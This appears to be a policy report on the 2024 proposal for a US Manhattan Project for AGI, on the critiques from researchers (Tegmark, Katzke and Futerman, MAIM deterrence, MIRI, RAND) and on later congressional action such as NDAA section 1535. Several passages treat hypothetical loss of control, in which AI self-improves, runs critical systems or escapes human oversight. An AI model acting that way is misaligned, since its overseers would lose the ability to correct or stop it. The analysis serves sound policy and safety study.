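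China wrote the exploration of AGI into its Five-Year Plan, its main planning document, sixteen months after the Commission called for an AGI program. The timing is poor evidence of a reaction, because a good deal happened in between, including DeepSeek's rise. According to Qian, Chinese scientists and state laboratories had been promoting AGI for years, describing it in the language of official policy, and their ideas gradually reached the top leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the world, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. The plan's list of promising technologies also closely follows what these scientists had been saying.

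Chinese leaders had more substantial American actions to respond to than a paragraph of advice from a commission with no power. Washington was restricting the chips China could buy, and American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. If Beijing decides to race, those actions will probably have influenced it more than the recommendation did. A Manhattan Project with tens of billions in federal money would have been a much stronger signal than a proposal for one, so China's muted reaction to the proposal does not show that the program would have been harmless.

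The two governments were still sending mixed signals in late 2026. In September Trump ruled out working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, jacquesthibs reports, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

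## How AI safety researchers responded

The AI safety researchers who answered the Commission mainly argued that winning the race to AGI would not help, because rivals might attack the leading country before it finished and the winner might be unable to control what it had built. Most of them did not base their case on what Beijing was doing. Obsolete, by contrast, had objected that the evidence for a Chinese race was thin, an objection that better evidence could have answered.

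### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. On 16 November 2024, three days before the Commission published its report, Euronews (2024) quoted him as saying that people had the whole idea of a geopolitical race to AGI wrong and that "it's just a suicide race". He added that if humanity goes extinct, nobody will care who was Chinese, French or American. He saw an arms race between American companies instead. He thought national safety standards could stop it, and he was "quite optimistic" that global ones would follow.

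Four days later Tegmark applied the phrase to the Commission's proposal. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) argues that AGI, being better than people at thinking and solving problems in general, would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. He says nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, or give it goals that match ours. A race leaves no time to find out and gives each side a reason to hand more and more decisions to the AI. In the end the AI might be running the financial and nuclear systems that keep the country safe, and it would no longer matter who had built it.

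The first step follows from the Commission's definition of AGI, at least on the strict reading, because a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task also surpasses the best AI researchers. On the looser reading, in which AGI only has to match people, it would probably still speed up research. But research also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, so progress might be slower than Tegmark expects.

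Tegmark had less support for his claim that the leading experts agree nobody can control such a system. Other critics of the proposal describe the experts as divided. Tegmark also cited the 2023 warning about human extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those executives evidently took the risk seriously, but they kept trying to build AGI, so they presumably did not think disaster was almost inevitable.

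The evidence was still unsettled in late 2026. In October METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and agreed that the danger of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. This gives little reassurance about AGI, which would by definition be much more capable.

Tegmark accused the Commission of "committing scientific fraud" by suggesting that people could almost certainly control AGI. The Commission made no such suggestion, because it never discussed the question in its pages on AI. That omission was a serious failing in a body that wanted to build AGI, but it was not fraud. Tegmark was fairer when he said that the report seemed to have had little input from AI experts.

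He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, for industry, science, education, health care and defense. This fit much of the Commission's own analysis, which was about such uses. But his short statement doesn't consider what the United States should do if China builds AGI anyway. That omission matters little if AGI can't be controlled, but someone who thinks control has an even chance of working will still care who owns the system, as Michael Kuiken told Axios he did.

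### How the case for racing turns on itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford, gives a more careful argument that doesn't depend on believing disaster is likely. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race and ask what else follows from them. They quote the Commission's recommendation as a sign that the idea of an American superintelligence project was gaining influence, although they thought the idea had not yet changed policy much.

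Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Kuiken's "perpetual strategic disadvantage" is much the same idea from the loser's side. This assumption holds only if AI's military value jumps suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual rise. The system must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would do, because a government that didn't understand would have no reason to race.

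The researchers deliberately focused their argument on superintelligence rather than AGI, because a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from having it first. Under the Commission's stricter threshold for AGI, its program would come close to pursuing superintelligence. Under the looser threshold, the researchers' argument applies less well, but the Commission's case for hurrying is also weaker.

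**War.** If China learned that the United States was a year away from a system that could disarm it, waiting would mean losing its nuclear deterrent for good. A government that cares most about survival might instead attack American data centers and chip factories, despite the risk of retaliation. That retaliation would be uncertain, because Washington also wants to avoid a nuclear war and the attack could be limited to hacking or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They also point out that advocates of an American lead give rivals cause for alarm, as when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "robust military superiority".

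Washington could avoid this danger if China had not recognized the stakes, but then China would not be racing. Washington could try to hide the project, but construction, power use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but this would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the model, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Moving all the work to one isolated site would make theft harder, but it would also let a single strike do more damage.

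All this gives China a motive to strike, but its leaders would have to be confident that the system was nearly ready, that a strike would stop it and that the Americans would hold back. Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. Rendall and colleagues describe a more ordinary danger, that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, even if nobody decided to bomb a data center.

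An AI system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. The assumption that AGI would give a decisive advantage therefore implies that losing control would do the greatest possible harm. It also implies that losing control is more likely, because such a lead requires very fast progress, probably with AI systems doing the AI research. Safety methods that worked on one model might fail on a successor many times more capable, and there would be little time to develop new ones. Competitive pressure would also draw money and people away from research on controlling AI.

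Katzke and Futerman claim that loss of control is more likely in the sort of world where racing would make sense. They take no position on how likely it is overall, so someone who puts the risk at 2 percent in calmer conditions can accept their claim.

**Concentrated power.** If the United States won the race to AGI and kept control of the system, whoever gave it orders, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. A coup would be much easier, and Congress and the courts would depend on the goodwill of a few people. A project run quickly and in secret would give the public little chance to prevent this.

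This is the best answer to Kuiken's preference for American democracy, because that democracy might not survive the victory. The United States remained a democracy after the Manhattan Project, but atomic bombs are little use for taking over one's own government. The recommendation made this problem harder to assess by leaving open who would own the system.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. They distinguish this from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is their reply to the argument, which a supporter of the program could make, that the United States has no choice because China will race whatever Washington does.

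The invented numbers in this table illustrate the difference. They show the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's values are the mirror image.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 1 |

If *r* is the chance that China restrains itself, American restraint is worth 4*r* on average, and racing is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*. Restraint is better when 4*r* is greater than 1 + 2*r*, which happens when *r* is above one half. At 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, while at 40 percent, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8.

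Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 4*r*, which is always one more than restraint is worth. Even if the Americans were certain that China would show restraint, they would do better to race. China would reason the same way, so both would race and each would get 1 instead of the 4 they would get if both showed restraint.

Katzke and Futerman's example has payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. Restraint is then the better choice if *r*, the probability that the rival also holds back, is above one in nine. A country could therefore do better to hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the result depends heavily on how much better joint restraint is than the other outcomes.

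The Commission seems to have assumed the second case, the prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does best by racing while the other holds back. It did not set out any payoffs, but it dedicated the program to racing and did not suggest finding out whether China would accept limits, which would be worth trying in a trust dilemma but pointless in a prisoner's dilemma. The recommendation may instead reflect Kuiken's view that an arms race was already under way. That would put *r* near zero and make racing the better choice in both cases. But somebody who held that view and preferred joint restraint would want to raise *r*, and nothing in the recommendation would do so.

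Katzke and Futerman accept that a rational country can end up racing. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States holds back. It considers losing control and being at China's mercy equally bad. Building carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, compared with 20 percent for holding back, so it builds. An agreement would be better than either option if China kept it, but the United States would need a way to verify that.

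Such checks could be imperfect, since they only need to raise *r* above the threshold. Katzke and Futerman suggest satellite observation of large data centers, whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips. They draw on research into why arms control is rare, which finds that agreements tend to fail when inspectors can't tell military from civilian use or when inspections expose other secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish because it would need the very largest data centers and the economy would not yet depend on its product.

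That is probably the weakest part of the paper. The companies that train the most advanced models also sell them to ordinary customers, often from the same data centers, and an inspector would have trouble identifying the training run at which product development became a bid for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the task would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed less compute. Their optimism also requires both governments to see the payoffs as they do, because an agreement fails if either side thinks winning alone is best.

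Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) continue this line of argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. According to the summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that introduced the paper to AI safety readers, a voluntary industry pause could not change the fact that governments want AI for military dominance. The three agreed with the Commission that the United States had to stay competitive, but they did not think it could safely try to win outright.

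*Superintelligence Strategy* makes an argument about rivals similar to Katzke and Futerman's. A country that builds superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it and has everyone else at its mercy if it keeps control, so other powers have good reason to stop the project either way. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks that covertly sabotage training runs, then move on to physical attacks on data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. An American program openly "dedicated to racing" would be an obvious target, and Washington could hardly claim to Beijing that it had another purpose.

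Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make this threat orderly. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes the policy. Governments would agree on increasingly severe responses, discuss which projects they would not tolerate, and allow inspections. They would avoid protecting their data centers so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing for a breakout. The main example of an intolerable project is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems does AI research without people. The original paper also called for keeping advanced chips away from dangerous users and for staying competitive in AI.

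Katzke and Futerman think a shared fear of conflict could sustain an agreement with little enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary governments would accept inspections only under pressure, and that the threat of sabotage would create that pressure.

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr answered the paper in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and argued that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason not to race, since it would also lose its program by giving in. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their other objections: neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons; intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war; and a country that reached superintelligence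 before the attack could block it, which rewards speed.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without a policy of deterrence. They also said the threat could help without stopping a rival completely, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose slower methods that alarmed others less. As for the lack of exact thresholds, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and other countries still seem unwilling to test the limit.

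The first reply is fair, and it counts against the Commission as much as against RAND, since a crash program would create the danger without a plan for managing it. The comparison with cyberattacks is less convincing, because a blackout is a visible event with victims, while progress in AI research is gradual and much of it stays inside a company.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superhuman AI, presses this point in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay argues that by the time thousands of AI systems are doing research on their own, it may be too late to respond. The plan for inspections also looks circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to threaten and needs a credible threat to get inspections. Sabotage might only cause delays. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about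 11 percent of those it could have reached. The essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can observe. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a while.

*Against racing to AGI* is more sympathetic to deterrence but warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

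Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that threats of sabotage might themselves be easy to deter. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking a data center. The United States could also protect its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation. They call this risky, but say it keeps open the chance of a decisive American victory and "isn't obviously riskier" than sabotage without clear rules. They came closer than any other critic of deterrence to defending an American bid for dominance.

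In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it 60 percent likely to respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If such attacks occur, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and his coauthors expect.

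The same estimates imply a 42 percent chance that China launches serious attacks, and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and he doesn't estimate in his essay how a crash program would change them.

Mazarr doubts the premise shared by the Commission and its critics. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and a usable weapon, so no single moment would give one country lasting control. He suggests that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps investing, improves its intelligence gathering and makes its infrastructure harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more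 resilient AI industry and consider the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage dangerous.

If Mazarr is right, a US program would be less likely to start a war, but the United States would also have less reason to pursue the program. A country that reached AGI a year after its rival could recover, and the United States would gain more from steady investment than from a sprint.

### The case for a project

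Some policy writers supported the goal but objected to using the Manhattan Project as the model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, call American leadership in AGI vital to the economy and national security. They argue that the Manhattan Project was too narrow to copy and that the Apollo program, which they describe as a whole-of-society effort, would be a better guide. Their proposal addresses a different concern from Tegmark's, since a broader program might spread the benefits of AGI more widely but would still be trying to build it.

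On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI safety discuss policy, the first reactions were mostly unhappy. Under a link to Tong's Reuters story, a commenter called sapphire wrote about crying all day and blamed people in the movement for helping to bring about the proposal. Leopold Aschenbrenner came from the same circles, and some thought his essay had influenced the Commission. Others refused to take the blame for him. One commenter said that many AI policy people had supported export controls on chips to China, which are hard to justify unless one already believes in a race.

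Phib, posting on the same forum, offered conditional support. Phib wrote that, "setting aside AI risk concerns", the government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognized that AGI was possible, because AGI could bring economic growth, a possible decisive advantage over adversaries and help with all sorts of problems. Phib doubted Jacob Helberg's claim that China was racing, so this argument did not depend on a Chinese threat. Most of the critics, however, thought the risks that Phib set aside were decisive.

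Safety researchers had their own reasons to want the government involved. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* argues that private companies may be unable to keep very powerful AI safe and secure. It notes that governments played a large part in developing nuclear weapons, space technology and telecommunications, and treats the Commission's proposal as a sign that the US government may want more control over AI too. On this view, the important question is what rules the project would have, and the Commission had proposed none.

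Two weeks after the recommendation, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, asked whether Western countries should combine their AGI work into a single project. This could end the race between American companies and might be easier to guard, but it would put a great deal of power in a few hands. Forethought found it very unclear whether combining the projects would be better overall, but guessed that it would be bad, mainly because of that concentration of power. It recommended making whichever arrangement emerged as good as possible.

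Some readers of the note were more favorable. One argued that fewer projects would mean less risk, because each separate attempt to build AGI is another chance to build a dangerous one. Another expected a central project to slow progress enormously, although the Commission wanted the project to make the United States go faster.

On LessWrong, another forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter in the thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* argued that the long contracts were important in practice. If federal money became a large share of revenue at the three biggest AI laboratories, the result would look like "soft nationalization", with the government gaining influence over the companies without buying them. On reflection, the commenter thought this would require a minimum of competence, and that the executive branch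 might instead pick one laboratory for political reasons, give it a lot of money under a vague contract and fail to supervise it. Another reader asked how often Congress acts on recommendations like this one. Someone pointed to a thinly traded prediction market on whether the United States would start such a project.

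## What Congress and the executive branch did

In the two years after the recommendation, Congress came closest to acting on it when it ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI. The committee must study and plan for AGI, but it has no mandate to build AGI and no budget of its own.

Early press coverage shows little of how lawmakers received the proposal. The Washington Times quoted Michael Kuiken in November 2024 but no member of Congress. When Kuiken and Randall Schriver spoke to Axios three months later, commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and administration officials. Axios saw broad bipartisan interest in outcompeting China. But Congress was mostly busy with reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget legislation with a simple majority in the Senate, and Axios expected work on specific bills to pick up later. Schriver thought the news about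 DeepSeek was timely for the administration's review of export controls, but he was not referring to the AGI program.

Some officials did compare AI to the Manhattan Project. In May 2025 the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" on social media. This doesn't show that anyone there had read the Commission's report, because Leopold Aschenbrenner had made the comparison before the Commission did, and Sam Altman had reportedly made it to intelligence officials in 2017.

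### The House task force

The House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, published a 273-page report on 17 December 2024, four weeks after the Commission's. None of its 15 chapters is about AGI. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) and *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (by the law firm DLA Piper, 2024) both summarize the report at length, chapter by chapter, and neither mentions AGI or a national program to build it. The report may still refer to AGI in passing, but it probably doesn't contain another proposal for a Manhattan Project.

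The task force supported government spending on AI, but in familiar ways. It backed federal research, which had received $2.9 billion in 2023, science teaching in schools, partnerships with companies, and moving university research to market more quickly. It also wanted better tracking of data centers' electricity use. It thought the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure should pay most of the cost, whereas the Commission had asked Congress to fund data center companies.

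The two bodies also disagreed about China's research performance. According to Kudrin and colleagues, the task force found that China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications, journal publications and journal citations. The Commission had counted far more citations for American papers. The difference may come from which publications each included. The task force did not ask for a crash program, even though its figures were less favorable to the United States.

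According to DLA Piper, the task force advised Congress against creating a grand regulatory framework all at once and wanted lawmakers to address demonstrable harms from AI-generated content instead of speculative ones. Members who thought this way had little reason to take up AGI, either as a goal or as a danger.

None of this is a rejection of the Commission's idea. The task force had been working since February 2024, and its report was presumably almost finished when the Commission published. The report also endorsed no specific bills. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it urged the House Armed Services Committee to lead hearings on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policies.

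### From an AGI committee to an "AI Futures" committee

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025) lists the bill's companion as S. 2296, the Senate's version of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). House and Senate negotiators included a revised version of Rounds's proposal in the compromise NDAA for fiscal year 2026, published on 7 December. The NDAA became law on 18 December 2025, thirteen months after the Commission's recommendation.

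The provision is section 1535. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces it in full in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The table compares the section with the Commission's proposal and Rounds's bill.

| | Commission, November 2024 | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Race to AGI and acquire it | Plan how the Pentagon would adopt AGI | Set Pentagon policy for AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
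| Definition of AGI | Matches people in all cognitive domains and surpasses the best at every task | Has the potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks | None |
| Money | Multiyear contracts with "associated funding" | Study purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Study broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Rival countries | Stay ahead of them | Assess their path toward "the goal of achieving" AGI | Assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by them |
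| Human control | Not mentioned | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails to keep people making decisions, and ways to override AI |

Rounds's bill was already far from what the Commission wanted, and the final law is even further. The bill would have required the committee to consider purchase commitments and loan guarantees, while Section 1535 requires only an estimate of the resources the Pentagon needs. The section is more detailed on control, requiring the committee to consider how commanders would keep oversight of their missions and how people could override an AI system.

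Section 1535 made a small but sensible change to the wording about rivals in Rounds's bill. The earlier wording presupposed that American adversaries were moving toward AGI, and the new wording allowed the committee to conclude that they weren't.

Less helpfully, the law repeatedly mentions AGI without defining it, although it defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem." DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition instead. The committee's members will have to decide for themselves which systems count as AGI. This is a smaller problem for a study than for the Commission's program, because no one's pay or job depends on the study's answer.

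In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents and public statements. The order gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one and told Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a better definition for Congress within 60 days (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI office, whose chief sits on the steering committee, became the Super Intelligence Office, but its programs continued as before, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). An American official who now speaks of leading in superintelligence may therefore mean only ordinary AI, and the new name is not evidence that the government adopted the Commission's goal.

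### What the committee has to do

Section 1535 gives the committee 13 named members. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The others are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard, four under secretaries, and the head of the AI office. The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department and from defense innovation centers, but the law reserves no seat for an AI developer.

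These officials have to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and when. The law requires them to look beyond the large models that American companies favor to other approaches, including brain-inspired computing and cognitive science. That should lead them to consider the Chinese routes to AGI that Hannas and his colleagues describe. They also have to work out how advanced AI would affect American commanders, how adversaries might use it, and how to defend against those uses.

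The secretary had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the law's AI provisions, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubt that this will be enough. They calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The law gives it no staff or budget, and its members already have demanding jobs, so they may delegate the work to subordinates who write something that satisfies Congress and put off the difficult disagreements. Still, the Pentagon has used such committees before to make progress in areas such as software and autonomous systems.

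As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the secretary had met the April deadline or whether the committee had held a meeting. They don't consider this alarming, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either one. No report had appeared by December 2026, but it wasn't due for almost two more months.

### Why a study is not a small Manhattan Project

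The committee's work could lead to a decision for or against building AGI. Its members might conclude that AGI is decades away, that China isn't trying to build it, or that the Pentagon should buy it from whichever company develops it. The Commission had recommended a program without first asking Congress to settle those questions.

Section 1535 also requires the Pentagon to prepare for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of very advanced AI systems, all of which it can do as a customer, using systems built by others. The Manhattan Project had to develop atomic bombs itself because it could not buy them.

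Kuiken could fairly object that the report is due 26 months after the Commission made its recommendation, since he had argued that officials should not wait to find out how far China had got. If AGI arrives in 2027, the study will come too late to help anyone decide whether to start a program that needs new power plants. If AGI takes ten years, the delay will have done little harm, and Congress will have avoided committing billions of dollars to contracts for the wrong technology. Officials' time also costs far less than the $10 billion to $30 billion that Kuiken wanted.

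The study is closer to what the witnesses told the Commission in February 2024 than to the Commission's own advice. Jacob Stokes had asked for regular Pentagon reporting on Chinese military AI, and Ngor Luong had wanted better analysis of Chinese technology. But neither Rounds's bill nor the final provision mentions the Commission or its hearing, so there is no more reason to credit the witnesses with section 1535 than to credit the Commission.

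Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, counted section 1535 among its policy wins. The group thought that preparing for the risks of future AI required planning and leadership now, a reason that had little to do with racing. A study was probably easier to pass than a program would have been, because people who wanted faster development and people who wanted more caution could both support it.

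### Senator Banks's questions

On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with suggestions for the committee's work and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. In the letter, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Banks started from much the same worry as Kuiken. He wrote that DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community by surprise and that the country had to avoid "strategic surprises".

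But where Kuiken wanted the government to act despite its ignorance, Banks wanted to reduce the ignorance. Among other things, he suggested that the committee find out:

- how large the gap between American and Chinese AI is, both in model performance and in total training compute;
- which scientists and officials shape Chinese thinking about AGI and superintelligence, and what they believe;
- whether AI systems could speed up AI research so much that one country gained "an enduring AI lead";
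- how the United States could detect a secret Chinese project from its power use, cooling or chip purchases;
- how China might sabotage American AI development, and what defenses exist.

Banks asked about what the commissioners had left out or taken for granted, and admitted that nobody knew whether AI would advance quickly or slowly. He also asked about sabotage, which Katzke and Futerman thought an American project would invite.

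In his letter, Senator Banks shared the Commission's fear of being surprised but wanted to gather intelligence first. He did not mention the Commission or propose an AGI program. He also did not ask whether American companies were moving too slowly without federal help, a question that a case for a Manhattan Project needs to answer.

Some of Banks's questions can't be answered from public documents, so the committee would have to rely on the intelligence agencies. Kuiken had warned his colleagues not to count on those agencies to notice a Chinese breakthrough. Detecting a hidden data center is probably easier than judging what the people inside have achieved, so Banks's last two questions look easier to answer than his first.

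### Money, contracts and priority ratings

Neither Section 1535 nor any other provision that Basumallik and colleagues analyze in detail contains any of the practical measures the Commission wanted, namely funding for AI companies, multiyear contracting authority and a DX rating. The AI section of the law is substantial. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that AI has its own subtitle. But the provisions mostly concern how the Pentagon uses AI and checks the systems it uses.

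Section 224 is the nearest thing to an AI research program. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025), it authorizes the secretary to establish national security AI institutes to support research, partnerships and training. The summary does not name AGI as a goal, and the institutes would still need a separate funding decision.

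Even without a Manhattan Project for AGI, the Pentagon's budget plan for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI, according to an Axios (2026) report on Banks's letter. That is within Kuiken's range for an AGI program, but the money was mainly for drones and other autonomous machines, and a drone that can find its own way to a target is not a step toward AGI.

The Pentagon also signed agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on classified military networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On 5 June Trump told Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing rules within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Both steps gave AI companies a better market, and the revenue may well help pay for AGI research. But the government was buying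 access to products and wanted several suppliers to compete for its business, rather than directing one national effort.

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 was closer to the Commission's thinking. Basumallik and colleagues quote its line that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kuiken had made a similar judgment about AGI. But the memo was about getting AI into military use, and a misaligned system on a Pentagon network is a more limited danger than a misaligned AGI. The new law also required the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slower development against the security benefits when it wrote rules for AI contractors, so Congress had not fully accepted Hegseth's view.

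Hegseth could have approved a DX rating for AGI without Congress, because the defense secretary can approve one for any program that meets the department's conditions. The law that created the steering committee did not require him to. Meanwhile, Congress was passing short extensions of the Defense Production Act, and the House committee's bill for a longer renewal would make a rating for AGI harder to obtain.

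Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that senior members of the administration had discussed the government taking shares in major AI companies, which the Commission had not asked for. It also reported that Altman had suggested OpenAI might give up some shares voluntarily. Owning shares might give the government some influence over a company's plans and taxpayers some of the profits, but buying existing shares from investors would not fund additional data centers.

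Congress probably did so little partly because companies had plenty of money. A senator who wanted to spend $30 billion on AGI in 2025 would have had to explain why businesses already investing ten times as much needed it. The Commission's definition and lack of a budget must also have made legislation harder, since staffers would have had to invent most of the program before writing a bill.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

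The next chance to create a program was the NDAA for fiscal 2027. Basumallik and colleagues reviewed the House and Senate committee drafts in July 2026 and expected many AI provisions, because few other bills were likely to pass in an election year. The provisions they describe cover autonomous weapons, purchasing, the reporting of AI failures, adversaries' AI capabilities, and the wider use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Basumallik and colleagues do not mention any provision for a national AGI program.

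The drafts on autonomous weapons illustrate the committees' concerns. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require it to identify the human commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate version has more detailed rules. Both address the near-term danger that officers will let software make decisions that people should make.

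Congress was still working on the annual bill on December 3, when, according to The Washington Sun, lawmakers were considering whether to use it to tighten controls on chip exports. Such controls would fit the Commission's 2024 analysis of AI but would not help start an AGI project.

### Testing and security

Other lawmakers treated very advanced AI mainly as a danger. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing program before release, and would fine those who did not comply at least $1 million a day. The program would test for signs that people could lose control of a system.

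Hawley and Blumenthal also wanted the Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, including nationalization. Their bill could therefore have put the government in charge of the most powerful AI, as some people imagined the Commission's program would, but the aim would have been to restrain the technology.

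In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system under which companies can give the government early access to their best models for evaluation. The order makes it national policy to promote AI innovation and security by "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). Senator Banks supported the order but wrote to the administration again that week. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026), he wanted any such testing of American systems to consider whether AI might become able to improve itself without human help. He had earlier asked officials to look for the same thing in China.

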